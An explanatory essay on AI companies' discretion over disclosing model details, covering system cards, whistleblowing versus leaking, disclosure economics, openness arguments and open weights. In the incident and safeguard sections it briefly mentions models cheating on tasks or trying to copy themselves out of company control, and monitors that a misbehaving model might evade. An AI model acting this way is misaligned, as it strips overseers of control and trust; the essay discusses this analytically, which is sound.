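# Whether AI companies should be trusted to decide what they disclose about their models, and what whistleblowing and leaks contribute

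## What AI companies can disclose, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It knows things about each model that outsiders cannot easily check, called model details here: the model's design, the data and computing power used to train it, its test results, its safeguards and its failures. A few laws now require some disclosure, but the company mostly decides what to disclose, to whom and when. Critics doubt that companies deserve this discretion, and employees have sometimes overridden it by reporting or leaking what their employer withheld.

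The main public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a form of one to two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which was discovered only after the products were in use. A model card would give the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and the model's performance for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that companies would keep some information secret. They noted in their template that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and added that the form was not meant to require companies to disclose proprietary training techniques.

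A system card covers both a model and the product built around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. By 2026, system cards typically covered capability tests, uses, safeguards and internal governance, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

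### The kinds of model detail

Design means the architecture, the training method and the size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers want this information to explain and reproduce results, while rivals want it to copy them. Charnock and colleagues point out that even knowing that one model is a trimmed or retrained version of another lets outsiders infer what safety training it probably had and trace where an unwanted behavior came from.

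More groups have an interest in training data. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) gives the example of biological sequence data, whose presence would help a government judge whether a model might help someone make a weapon. Competitors would learn which data deals to imitate. Copyright holders might find evidence for a lawsuit, which a company may count as misuse, though there seems to be little reason for anyone else to do so.

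Regulators often use computing power as a trigger for extra scrutiny, and it also works as a cross-check. Training time, computing power, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly proportional to one another, so a government that has all four figures can check whether a company's account is consistent, as Belfield notes. A competitor can use the same figures to estimate costs and guess a release date. Publishing the share of computing power that a company devotes to its own research carries a subtler risk, because rivals who see that share jump may speed up their own work.

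Customers can use test results to judge what a model can reliably do, and policymakers can use them to judge how close it is to having dangerous abilities. Criminals could also use them to choose a model. How useful the results are to honest readers depends on other details, such as whether the model saw the test questions in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores along with a check of how many questions had appeared in the training data, and admits that parts of BIG-bench, a standard test, were accidentally included in that data. But outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI did not release the training data.

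A description of a model's safeguards can help both defenders and attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can mostly describe without harm, from the monitors and filters that catch violations, where specifics may help an attacker (or a misbehaving model) evade them. Outside scrutiny of monitors and filters is still useful. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

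Incidents are actual failures, such as a model cheating on its task or trying to copy itself out of the company's control. Regulators and other developers need incident reports to learn how often these failures happen and how serious they are. But an attacker could exploit a vulnerability that a company discloses before fixing it. Companies themselves worry mostly about their reputation, and Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that a company required to publish unflattering findings about its internal practices may stop looking for them.

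A developer can also disclose the model itself by openly releasing its weights, the trained parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the model. Academics can study it without asking permission, but people with harmful aims can also study and retrain it. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are released.

### The possible recipients

AI companies can disclose information to selected parties without publishing it, a distinction often lost in arguments about secrecy. In 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they handle risk, except where this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still give more detailed information to "trusted actors" such as home governments, as appropriate. In Belfield's example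 of how this could work for security, a company tells the public whether its protection meets its own commitments, and tells the government exactly where it stands on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

The public includes academics, journalists and anyone harmed by a model who wants redress. Publishing information lets the most people spot errors, but it also lets every rival read it. Companies can tell a regulator more because it can keep the information confidential. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Regulators need information to use their powers effectively. Without transparency, they "can't even pose the right questions", Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

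Customers, mainly businesses that build products on a model, need to know its limits before they commit to it. Model cards were originally meant for these customers, as well as for policymakers and the people a model affects.

An outside evaluator is an independent body with access to a developer's models, records or staff. That access may be limited to sending the model questions, as any paying user can. For more extensive access, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training details, source code, logs and versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, but notes that in practice the developer still decides what access to give. The developer may also decide what the public learns afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options ranging from no disclosure, to a statement only that a review took place, to a summary or a detailed report.

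People tend to forget that companies also decide what to disclose to their own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a version of Anthropic's safety policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Under that version, ordinary employees were to get summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards, with highly sensitive material removed. This may be sensible security, but an employee who suspects something is wrong may therefore hold only part of the evidence.

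Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a high-level summary and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and evaluators. They concede that a reader without access to the models can hardly verify such a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be used against them if their claims turn out to be false. This seems a little too optimistic, because the record deters false claims only if the truth is likely to come out. When models are used only inside the company, the obvious ways for that to happen are through an evaluator, an investigation or an insider.

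### Disclosure, whistleblowing, leaking and theft

Four different acts can carry model details out of the hands of the people who control them, and news coverage often blurs them.

Authorised disclosure is release with the company's permission, whether publicly in a system card or privately to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The recipient may be inside the company. Several companies run internal channels for such reports, and in October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy for them, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A leak occurs when confidential information reaches outsiders without the company's permission, whatever the motive. Theft also gets information out without permission, but the thief is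 an outsider who never had legitimate access, such as a hacker who breaks in and copies a model's weights.

A disclosure counts as whistleblowing because of what it reports and to whom, and as a leak because it is made without permission, so it can be both. An engineer who reports a hidden safety failure to the company's board is whistleblowing but not leaking. If she tells a newspaper the launch date of the next model, she is leaking, but she isn't whistleblowing because the date reveals no wrongdoing. If she sends the newspaper the internal memo about the safety failure, hoping that publicity will force the company to fix it, she is doing both.

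The best-known American example is Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, who secretly helped the *Washington Post* with its Watergate reporting in the 1970s. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* calls him a whistleblower. He also fits its definition of a leaker as an anonymous source who discloses unauthorised information about an organisation's inner workings. That definition comes from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Dana Gold of that group objects to the overlap in usage because "leaker" is pejorative and denies people credit for serving the public interest. Her complaint is fair as a description of politics, but for analysis it is better to use "leak" neutrally and ask separately whether the information exposed a danger and whether the law protects the person who passed it on.

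Many leaks expose no misconduct. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The company lost control of when the weights became public, but the leak revealed no wrongdoing.

### How the present custom arose

Two decisions by OpenAI strongly influenced what AI companies now publish. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation, automated spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of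 the larger models.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages it watched for misuse and shared the model with four research institutions, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. One of them, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that GPT-2 could be retrained to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in actual use, but acknowledged that it could not see everything that skilled groups or states were doing. The lack of evidence also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

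*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the GPT-2 release, describes how other developers responded. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in increments, Hugging Face held back some internal models, and Salesforce published an analysis of social effects alongside its model. Developers could now withhold a model without embarrassment, but they had some duty to explain why. This restraint was not universal. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University went ahead and released a similar model, partly to show that it could.

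They could attempt this because OpenAI had described what it withheld. It had published that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, and how it chose the pages. Google was still publishing such details in April 2022 for PaLM, a model it did not release. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists what Google disclosed, including PaLM's 540 billion parameters, its 780 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and the kinds of source the text came from.

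OpenAI broke with the practice of publishing technical details when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It sold access to the model but did not disclose its size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. Its report cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023). He said the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable. In another interview published the same day, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he said of the company's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

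The same report came with a long system card on risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and on what OpenAI had done about them. OpenAI also promised further technical details to outside parties of its choosing, who could advise on how much to reveal. Rivals came to see their obligations to the public differently. By October 2023 Bommasani was saying that companies in the field were becoming less transparent, and Stanford HAI gave GPT-4 as its example. That does not prove GPT-4 caused the change, since every company faced the commercial pressure Sutskever described. Still, the contents of later system cards fit a pattern in which developers were under pressure to report tests and safeguards, but much less to explain how they had built their models.

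Whether this bargain serves anyone but the companies depends partly on whether a company left to choose discloses what others need, when they need it. A researcher can test this by finding someone whose decision depended on a particular fact and checking whether the company told them before they decided. A customer who hears of a serious flaw after signing the contract was told too late, however frank the report. A confidential warning that reaches a regulator in time counts in the company's favour, even if the public hears nothing. An unreported hole in a safeguard is a good test case, but GPT-4's parameter count is a poor one because it is hard to name a safety decision that depended on it. Such cases are hard to find, and any count of known failures to disclose is a minimum because it leaves out the secrets that companies have kept successfully.

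## The arguments for withholding and for disclosing

A company does not always profit from withholding a fact, because customers may notice the silence and assume the worst. Some economists have concluded that companies will therefore disclose what they know even when no law requires it. If that were true of AI, it would hardly matter whether frontier developers could be trusted to decide what to disclose, because they would lose business if they abused that discretion.

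### Why silence can unravel

Economists call this prediction unravelling. Sanford Grossman explained it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, customers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors.

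The same reasoning works for a market with many sellers. Suppose that the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its own model's quality, and that customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Disclosure is free and companies can't lie. If every company stays silent, customers pay 50, the average, for any model. Companies above 50 then gain by disclosing, which leaves only the lower half silent, so customers pay silent companies only 25. Companies above 25 then disclose too, and the price for the rest falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

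Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything. Milgrom meant the argument to cover regulators too, since a regulated firm presenting its case to an official is in much the same position as a salesman.

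Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it adds nothing to a law against lying. It may also do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. But he advised readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", since the result fails once disclosure is costly. He also conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law may help when a product, such as a house, can go wrong in so many ways that the buyer doesn't know what to ask.

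Customers for a frontier model, like house buyers, may not know what to ask about. A customer who doesn't know that a model may have seen the test questions during training won't be suspicious when the company fails to mention it. Even well-informed customers have limited time. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports his best results. If a company runs 20 comparable tests and publishes its five best scores, a careful reader can infer that the other 15 are no better than the lowest of the five, but she can't tell how much worse they are.

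### When disclosure is costly

In his Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith explains how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Call the cost c, and let t be the quality of a company that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, customers pay t, which leaves it with t − c. If it stays silent, customers pay the average quality of all silent companies. Those qualities range from 0 to t, so the average is t/2. The company is indifferent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

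If the cost c is 0, all companies disclose. Companies below 20 stay silent if c is 10, and companies below 60 stay silent if c is 30. If c is 50 or more, no company discloses. Customers are rational in every case, but when c is 30 they can't tell a silent company at 5 from one at 55.

The cost of disclosure might be the expense of running and checking a test, but for AI companies the larger cost is probably the proprietary cost, meaning what a company loses when disclosure helps its rivals. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information more broadly, as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Under that definition, evidence that a developer trained on pirated books would be proprietary, because disclosing it could lead to an expensive lawsuit. The narrower definition is better for judging secrecy, since the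 public has some reason to protect a company's inventions but none to protect it from a valid legal claim.

How much a company loses by disclosing news depends on what rivals would do with it. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, such as a fall in one company's own costs, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. Companies will readily announce the first kind and tend to withhold the second. A new training method that rivals could copy is the second kind, and the proprietary cost of disclosing it may be enormous. A test score reveals much less, because it shows how well the model performs but not how to build it.

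A high proprietary cost explains why a company withholds information, but it doesn't show that withholding it benefits the public. Smith points out that disclosure can help others even as it costs the company. If a developer loses sales because rivals have learned a cheaper way to train models, the rivals and their customers gain. So anyone who defends secrecy on commercial grounds also needs to show that the developer's loss will eventually hurt the public, for instance by discouraging research.

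### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

Companies may stay silent even when disclosing information costs them nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. One answer, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

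Suppose that half of all companies have no test result and that disclosure costs nothing. Customers can't tell whether a silent company hasn't tested, in which case its expected quality is 50, or is hiding a bad result. They therefore pay every silent company according to the average quality of the silent group. A company gains from disclosing only if its result is above that average, which is about 41 on the 0 to 100 scale. Out of 100 companies, 50 are silent because they have no result, about 21 are silent because their result is below 41, and about 29 disclose. A company that scored 10 is paid as if it had scored 41.

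It takes surprisingly few untested companies to provide this cover. If only one company in ten lacks a result, those below about 24 can still hide, and if only one in a hundred does, those below 9 can. Combining the two obstacles makes things worse:

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent if every company has a result | Who stays silent, among companies with a result, if half have none |
|---|---|---|
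| 0 | nobody | those below 41 |
| 10 | those below 20 | those below 52 |
| 30 | those below 60 | those below 75 |
| 50 | everyone | everyone |

For AI companies, which column applies depends on the fact in question. A developer knows how many parameters its model has and how much computing power it used, so if it doesn't disclose them, it must expect disclosure to harm it in some way. Dye's argument fits tests for dangerous capabilities well, because a customer who finds no result for a particular test in a system card usually can't tell whether the company never ran it, ran it informally and saw nothing clear, or ran it and disliked the result.

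It also affects whether companies will test at all. In the example where half the companies are untested and disclosure costs nothing, a company that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so customers pay it about 59 on average, compared with 41 for an untested company. Suppose a law makes companies publish every result they have but doesn't require them to test. Customers would know that a silent company had not tested and would pay it 50. Companies that tested would also receive 50 on average, so testing would not earn them any more from customers. This is a simple version of METR's worry that companies forced to publish unflattering findings will stop looking for them. Testing wouldn't vanish, because the main honest reason to test, which the example leaves out, is to find and fix faults. But a rule that requires testing as well as publication avoids the problem.

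More precise tests might also help. Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises the economist Robert Verrecchia's findings that more companies stay silent as disclosure becomes costlier, and that fewer do as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information damages a company more. If every developer ran the same well-defined test, a missing score would look worse than a missing result from a test that only one company used.

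### Harm that customers do not pay for

All of this assumes that customers care about the withheld fact, and often they don't. A business choosing a model to write its software wants to know how well the model codes, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack on someone else. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and the price doesn't reflect it.

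The earlier example shows how much this matters if a safety score from 0 to 100 replaces quality and disclosure still costs 10. If each point of safety adds 1 to what customers will pay, companies scoring below 20 stay silent, as before. If each point adds only 0.25, companies below 80 stay silent, and if it adds 0.2, nobody discloses. Companies are therefore under the least pressure to disclose the facts that matter most to outsiders.

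Grossman argued that sellers can offer warranties when a product's quality is too hard to describe. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and customers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. He was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. An AI company could similarly compensate customers for losses caused by its model's wrong answers. But a warranty wouldn't cover bystanders, who have no contract with the company, and the worst harms could exceed anything the company could pay.

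Regulators and employees can supply some of the missing pressure to disclose. Smith notes that the "price" in these arguments can stand for any response to a disclosure. If a regulator refused to approve a model without evidence of a particular test, or talented staff avoided companies that published nothing on safety, companies would again lose by staying silent. A regulator who applied Milgrom's extreme scepticism would treat an unreported test as a failed one. This would be harsh on an honest company that had not tested, but it would give that company a good reason to test.

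These theories also underestimate how much bad news companies volunteer. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. He suggests that managers want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they withhold a problem. An AI company might report an embarrassing failure for the same self-interested reasons. Laboratory experiments have tested whether real customers are as suspicious as Grossman and Milgrom assumed.

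### The case for secrecy

The economic argument doesn't show that companies will disclose enough if left alone. But more disclosure isn't always better, because some facts are dangerous or costly to release.

The most obvious danger of disclosure is misuse. Whether publishing a fact helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on what defenders can do with it. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its maker can write a fix and send it to most users quickly, so telling the maker first and the public later tends to favour defence. For some technologies there may be no comparable fix. Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and prohibitively expensive to protect against it. In that scenario, if many independent groups had the technology, one would eventually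 release the organism, by accident or on purpose. A developer that discovered a way to make its model help engineer such an organism would have a strong reason not to publish the method. That reason would be weaker if attackers already knew the method or would soon find it themselves.

Security is a related argument for withholding. Criminals, rival companies and foreign states may want to steal a model's weights, and they would benefit from knowing where the company stores them, which employees can access them and which defences have failed. This justifies secrecy about a fairly narrow set of facts, and a company can still say whether it meets its own security commitments. If a hostile state has already stolen a training method, continuing to hide it only keeps it from honest researchers, though outsiders will rarely know when this has happened.

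Companies also say they need secrecy to earn a return on research. Bostrom traces the argument to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who argued that temporary monopoly profits reward innovation. If every competitor can use an idea immediately, nobody may want to pay for the next one. Bostrom lists several reasons to doubt that openness would make research collapse. Copying takes time, so the originator still gets a head start. A company can profit by owning something the idea makes more valuable, as a mine owner profits from a better extraction method even when other mines copy it. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so openness helps with recruitment. Labs would also waste less effort duplicating one another's work.

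He concluded that one developer's choice to be more open would probably speed up progress, while the effect of a rule imposed on everyone was ambiguous. This supports secrecy less than companies might like. The argument also concerns innovation in general, and it applies far better to training methods than to safety tests.

Bostrom's most important argument for secrecy is that if all developers know the same algorithms, their capabilities will be closer together, and the leader of the race will find it harder to slow down. He gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of a powerful AI system is finished. A developer two years ahead could do this work and stay in front, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead, possibly to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe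 one. As more developers approach the frontier, it also becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for them all to agree to wait.

The racing argument seems sound, but secrecy benefits the public only if the leading company uses its lead to pause or slow down. A developer that guards its methods and still releases models as fast as it can gets the commercial advantage of secrecy without providing the safety benefit. Sutskever said OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details mainly because of competition. A lead gained for commercial reasons could still be used to slow down, but a company that relies on the racing argument should be willing to say under what conditions it would pause. The racing problem doesn't require it to keep those conditions secret.

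### The case for openness

Bostrom's best argument on the other side is that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capabilities. They get constant objective feedback on what their system can do, because it either solves a problem or doesn't, but they get much less feedback on whether it is safe. Outsiders can correct this bias. They would also speed up work on capabilities, but if groupthink mainly distorts judgments about risk, they would help safety more.

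He adds that outsiders may be relatively more interested in safety because it is a public good, whereas insiders have more to gain from performance. The effect could be reversed for an unusually altruistic developer, because less conscientious outsiders could dilute its efforts. Many AI companies might claim to be this exception, and outsiders need information about a company to judge its claim.

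Outside checking doesn't always require publication. David Rein of METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems using access that the public didn't have. So the argument for outside checking supports giving someone independent the means to check a claim, but only sometimes supports publishing the information, although publishing has the advantage that the company doesn't choose who looks.

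Sharing safety techniques has a separate benefit. If one developer finds a way to stop its models from deceiving users without losing much performance, the world is safer when rivals use it too. The racing argument then favors disclosure, because rivals who can copy the safeguard give up less performance by being careful, which makes it easier for everyone to be careful. Bostrom describes openness about safety techniques as "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much about other things.

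Openness also makes accountability possible, because people can hold a company to its promises only if they can find out when it breaks them. A government can intervene in time only if it knows roughly what the systems can do. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities and plans would help society prepare and would show a government when and where to step in. He thinks the overall effect is mixed, because the same information may intensify the race to develop AI. But he stresses that this foresight doesn't require technical details or code. Publishing code could make government control harder by spreading the technology to more developers in more countries.

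Finally, openness might disperse power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create highly capable AI and determine its values. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Bostrom). Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits, but he was unsure who would gain influence instead. If everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and governments and the rich can buy it. But if the last missing piece is a single clever idea, sharing the rest gives a small group a better chance of finding it and winning.

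Many competing AI systems wouldn't necessarily keep one another in check, either. Open development encourages labs to build on the same code, so their systems may share the same flaw. Bostrom offered all these arguments tentatively and had no data to weigh them with. He was also writing when Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest research, so he was asking about a little more openness in an already quite open field. Frontier developers have since become much more secretive, so further disclosure may now bring larger benefits.

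### Open weights

The sharpest dispute is over releasing a model's weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes disagreement over whether open models help or hinder oversight, how malicious people might use them, and whether they spread power more evenly across the industry. It quotes Yann LeCun, who long led Meta's AI research and favours openness. He considers the short-term dangers of proprietary systems that control what everyone reads and sees considerably higher than those of "any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open-source ones. He also believes openness has overwhelming benefits for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity.

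LeCun compares a world dominated by closed systems with one that has open alternatives. People judging a particular release usually ask about its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and existing open models. This is a sensible correction to lists of frightening things an open model could do, since a criminal may be able to do most of them without it. The same reasoning applies to the benefits, because another release adds less to science if researchers can already study a similar open model.

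But the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. If ten developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the total risk may have grown a great deal. Comparing a model with other open models therefore measures something different from comparing it with a world without any. A release that adds little risk today may also add more next year if people find better ways to retrain the model or connect it to other tools, and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

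Letting people download a model's weights also makes it harder to defend against misuse. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can change the safeguards for every user at once. It cannot do this for weights that people have already downloaded, and a malicious user can remove the safeguards altogether. A useful test of an open model must therefore measure what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

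Bostrom's arguments need some adjustment for the release of model weights, because he mostly discussed openness about code and scientific ideas. He expected developers who shared these to remain unequal because their access to computing power and data would differ. Releasing weights gives away the product of that computing power and data. A small group that could not afford to train the model can still run and modify it, which strengthens both the argument that openness disperses power and the argument that it helps attackers.

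Open weights are also an incomplete form of transparency. Anyone can test the model, which removes the company's control over who examines it. But testers can't learn from the weights what data the company used or which warnings its staff raised before release. A developer can keep its weights closed and still publish detailed test results, so someone who thinks releasing weights is too dangerous can consistently demand much more disclosure about everything else.

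### Which reasons apply to which details

Companies often defend secrecy in general terms, but most of the reasons for it justify withholding only some facts. The case is strongest for a training recipe, because rivals can copy it, which reduces the return on research and narrows the lead that might allow a careful developer to pause. For Bostrom, whether to publish science and code depended on how close dangerously advanced AI was. If it is far off, whatever a developer publishes now will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so openness does little harm. The harm grows as dangerous AI gets closer. Even so, a company can reveal a safety-relevant consequence of its design without revealing the design. If a change makes a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, the company can report how much harder without explaining how to reproduce the change.

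A carefully filtered training dataset may be expensive to assemble and worth protecting, and publishing a collection of dangerous biological data would be reckless. But neither reason justifies a company's refusal to say that it included such data, or to answer whether it had the right to use someone's work.

Withholding test results is harder to justify, because the argument that companies need secrecy to earn a return on their research is weak for them. Publishing a score may still prompt rivals to hurry or help criminals choose a model. Those risks are a reason to be careful with the details of a dangerous-capability test, such as the exact prompts that produced useful instructions, but a poor reason to hide that the model crossed a danger threshold, particularly if the company is about to sell it. A company should at least say which tests it ran, because outsiders otherwise can't tell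 whether it withheld an unwelcome result or never ran the test.

Among safeguards, the misuse argument for withholding applies to how monitors and filters work, but mostly not to the training methods that Charnock and colleagues thought safe to describe. A filter's failure rate is more like a test result, and customers and regulators need it more than attackers do.

The risk of misuse usually justifies delaying disclosure of an incident only until the company has fixed the vulnerability, and the company may need to warn affected customers or a regulator sooner. If the company can't fix the vulnerability, keeping secret how to exploit it may remain justified for a long time, but the people exposed still have a claim to know that the danger exists.

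The case for secrecy is weakest for a company's goals, governance and plans. Bostrom thought openness about them was generally desirable, because competitors who believe they will share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Publishing a rule about who can stop a release helps an attacker very little. It can be commercially awkward, since investors may dislike learning that a safety committee could delay a product for six months, but that awkwardness helps make the commitment credible.

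## What studies of other industries show about disclosure and whistleblowing

Unravelling works only if customers treat silence as bad news, and in laboratory experiments many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders told them. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the full unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted did not occur.

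The players also stated their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many assumed that withheld information was more favorable than it was, which gave senders good reason to withhold it.

In the earlier example of companies with qualities from 0 to 100, a few trusting customers are enough to keep the lowest-quality companies silent. Suppose that disclosure is free and every company knows its quality, but a fifth of customers assume a silent company is average and would pay it 50. The rest correctly work out which companies are silent, and the price is the average of what all customers would pay. Companies with a quality below about 17 then stay silent. If half of customers are this trusting, the cutoff rises to about 33.

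Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. A business that uses a model to write software gets feedback every day, so it may learn which companies to distrust when they don't disclose something. But it will rarely find out what a company withheld about a test for dangerous capabilities. The experiment doesn't show how much better a large customer with its own specialists would do, so it helps to look at a real market.

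### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens. County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, and in response to the broadcast they began in January 1998 to give each one a card for its window. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the number itself for anything lower. Some cities in the county made posting compulsory at once. Others took months, and until then their restaurants received the same card but could choose whether to show it.

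In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used these differences in timing to study 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but about 10 points of that rise came from changes in the scoring rules. They attributed 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.25 to voluntary ones.

Customers noticed the cards. Before 1998 a change in a restaurant's score made no detectable difference to its revenue. Compulsory posting raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and by about 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Where posting was voluntary, A-grade restaurants gained only 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie could not statistically distinguish the effects of B and C grades from that of an A. They suggest that customers had heard on the news that posting was compulsory and took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't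 come yet. If so, restaurants hiding a bad grade could pass as uninspected, just as companies hiding bad results can pass as untested in Dye's theory.

Scores rose by similar amounts under voluntary and compulsory posting. Jin and Leslie do not treat this as support for unravelling, because owners in the cities that were slower to make posting compulsory may have expected the requirement soon and started cleaning up early.

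Some of the improvement also came from lenient grading. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards were introduced, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The inspectors were public officials with no stake in the restaurants, whereas AI companies mostly grade themselves.

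Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner, and estimated that compulsory grade cards cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

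Ho and colleagues then showed that it probably doesn't hold up. Jin and Leslie had five years of hospital data, with only 309 to 431 relevant admissions a year in the whole county. Ho and colleagues extended the data to 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that laboratories and doctors must file by law. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and it was fading just as the cards arrived. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell further in 1998:

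| Year | Los Angeles, reported cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, reported cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced the cards in 1998. They found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles, though none of those counties had changed its policy.

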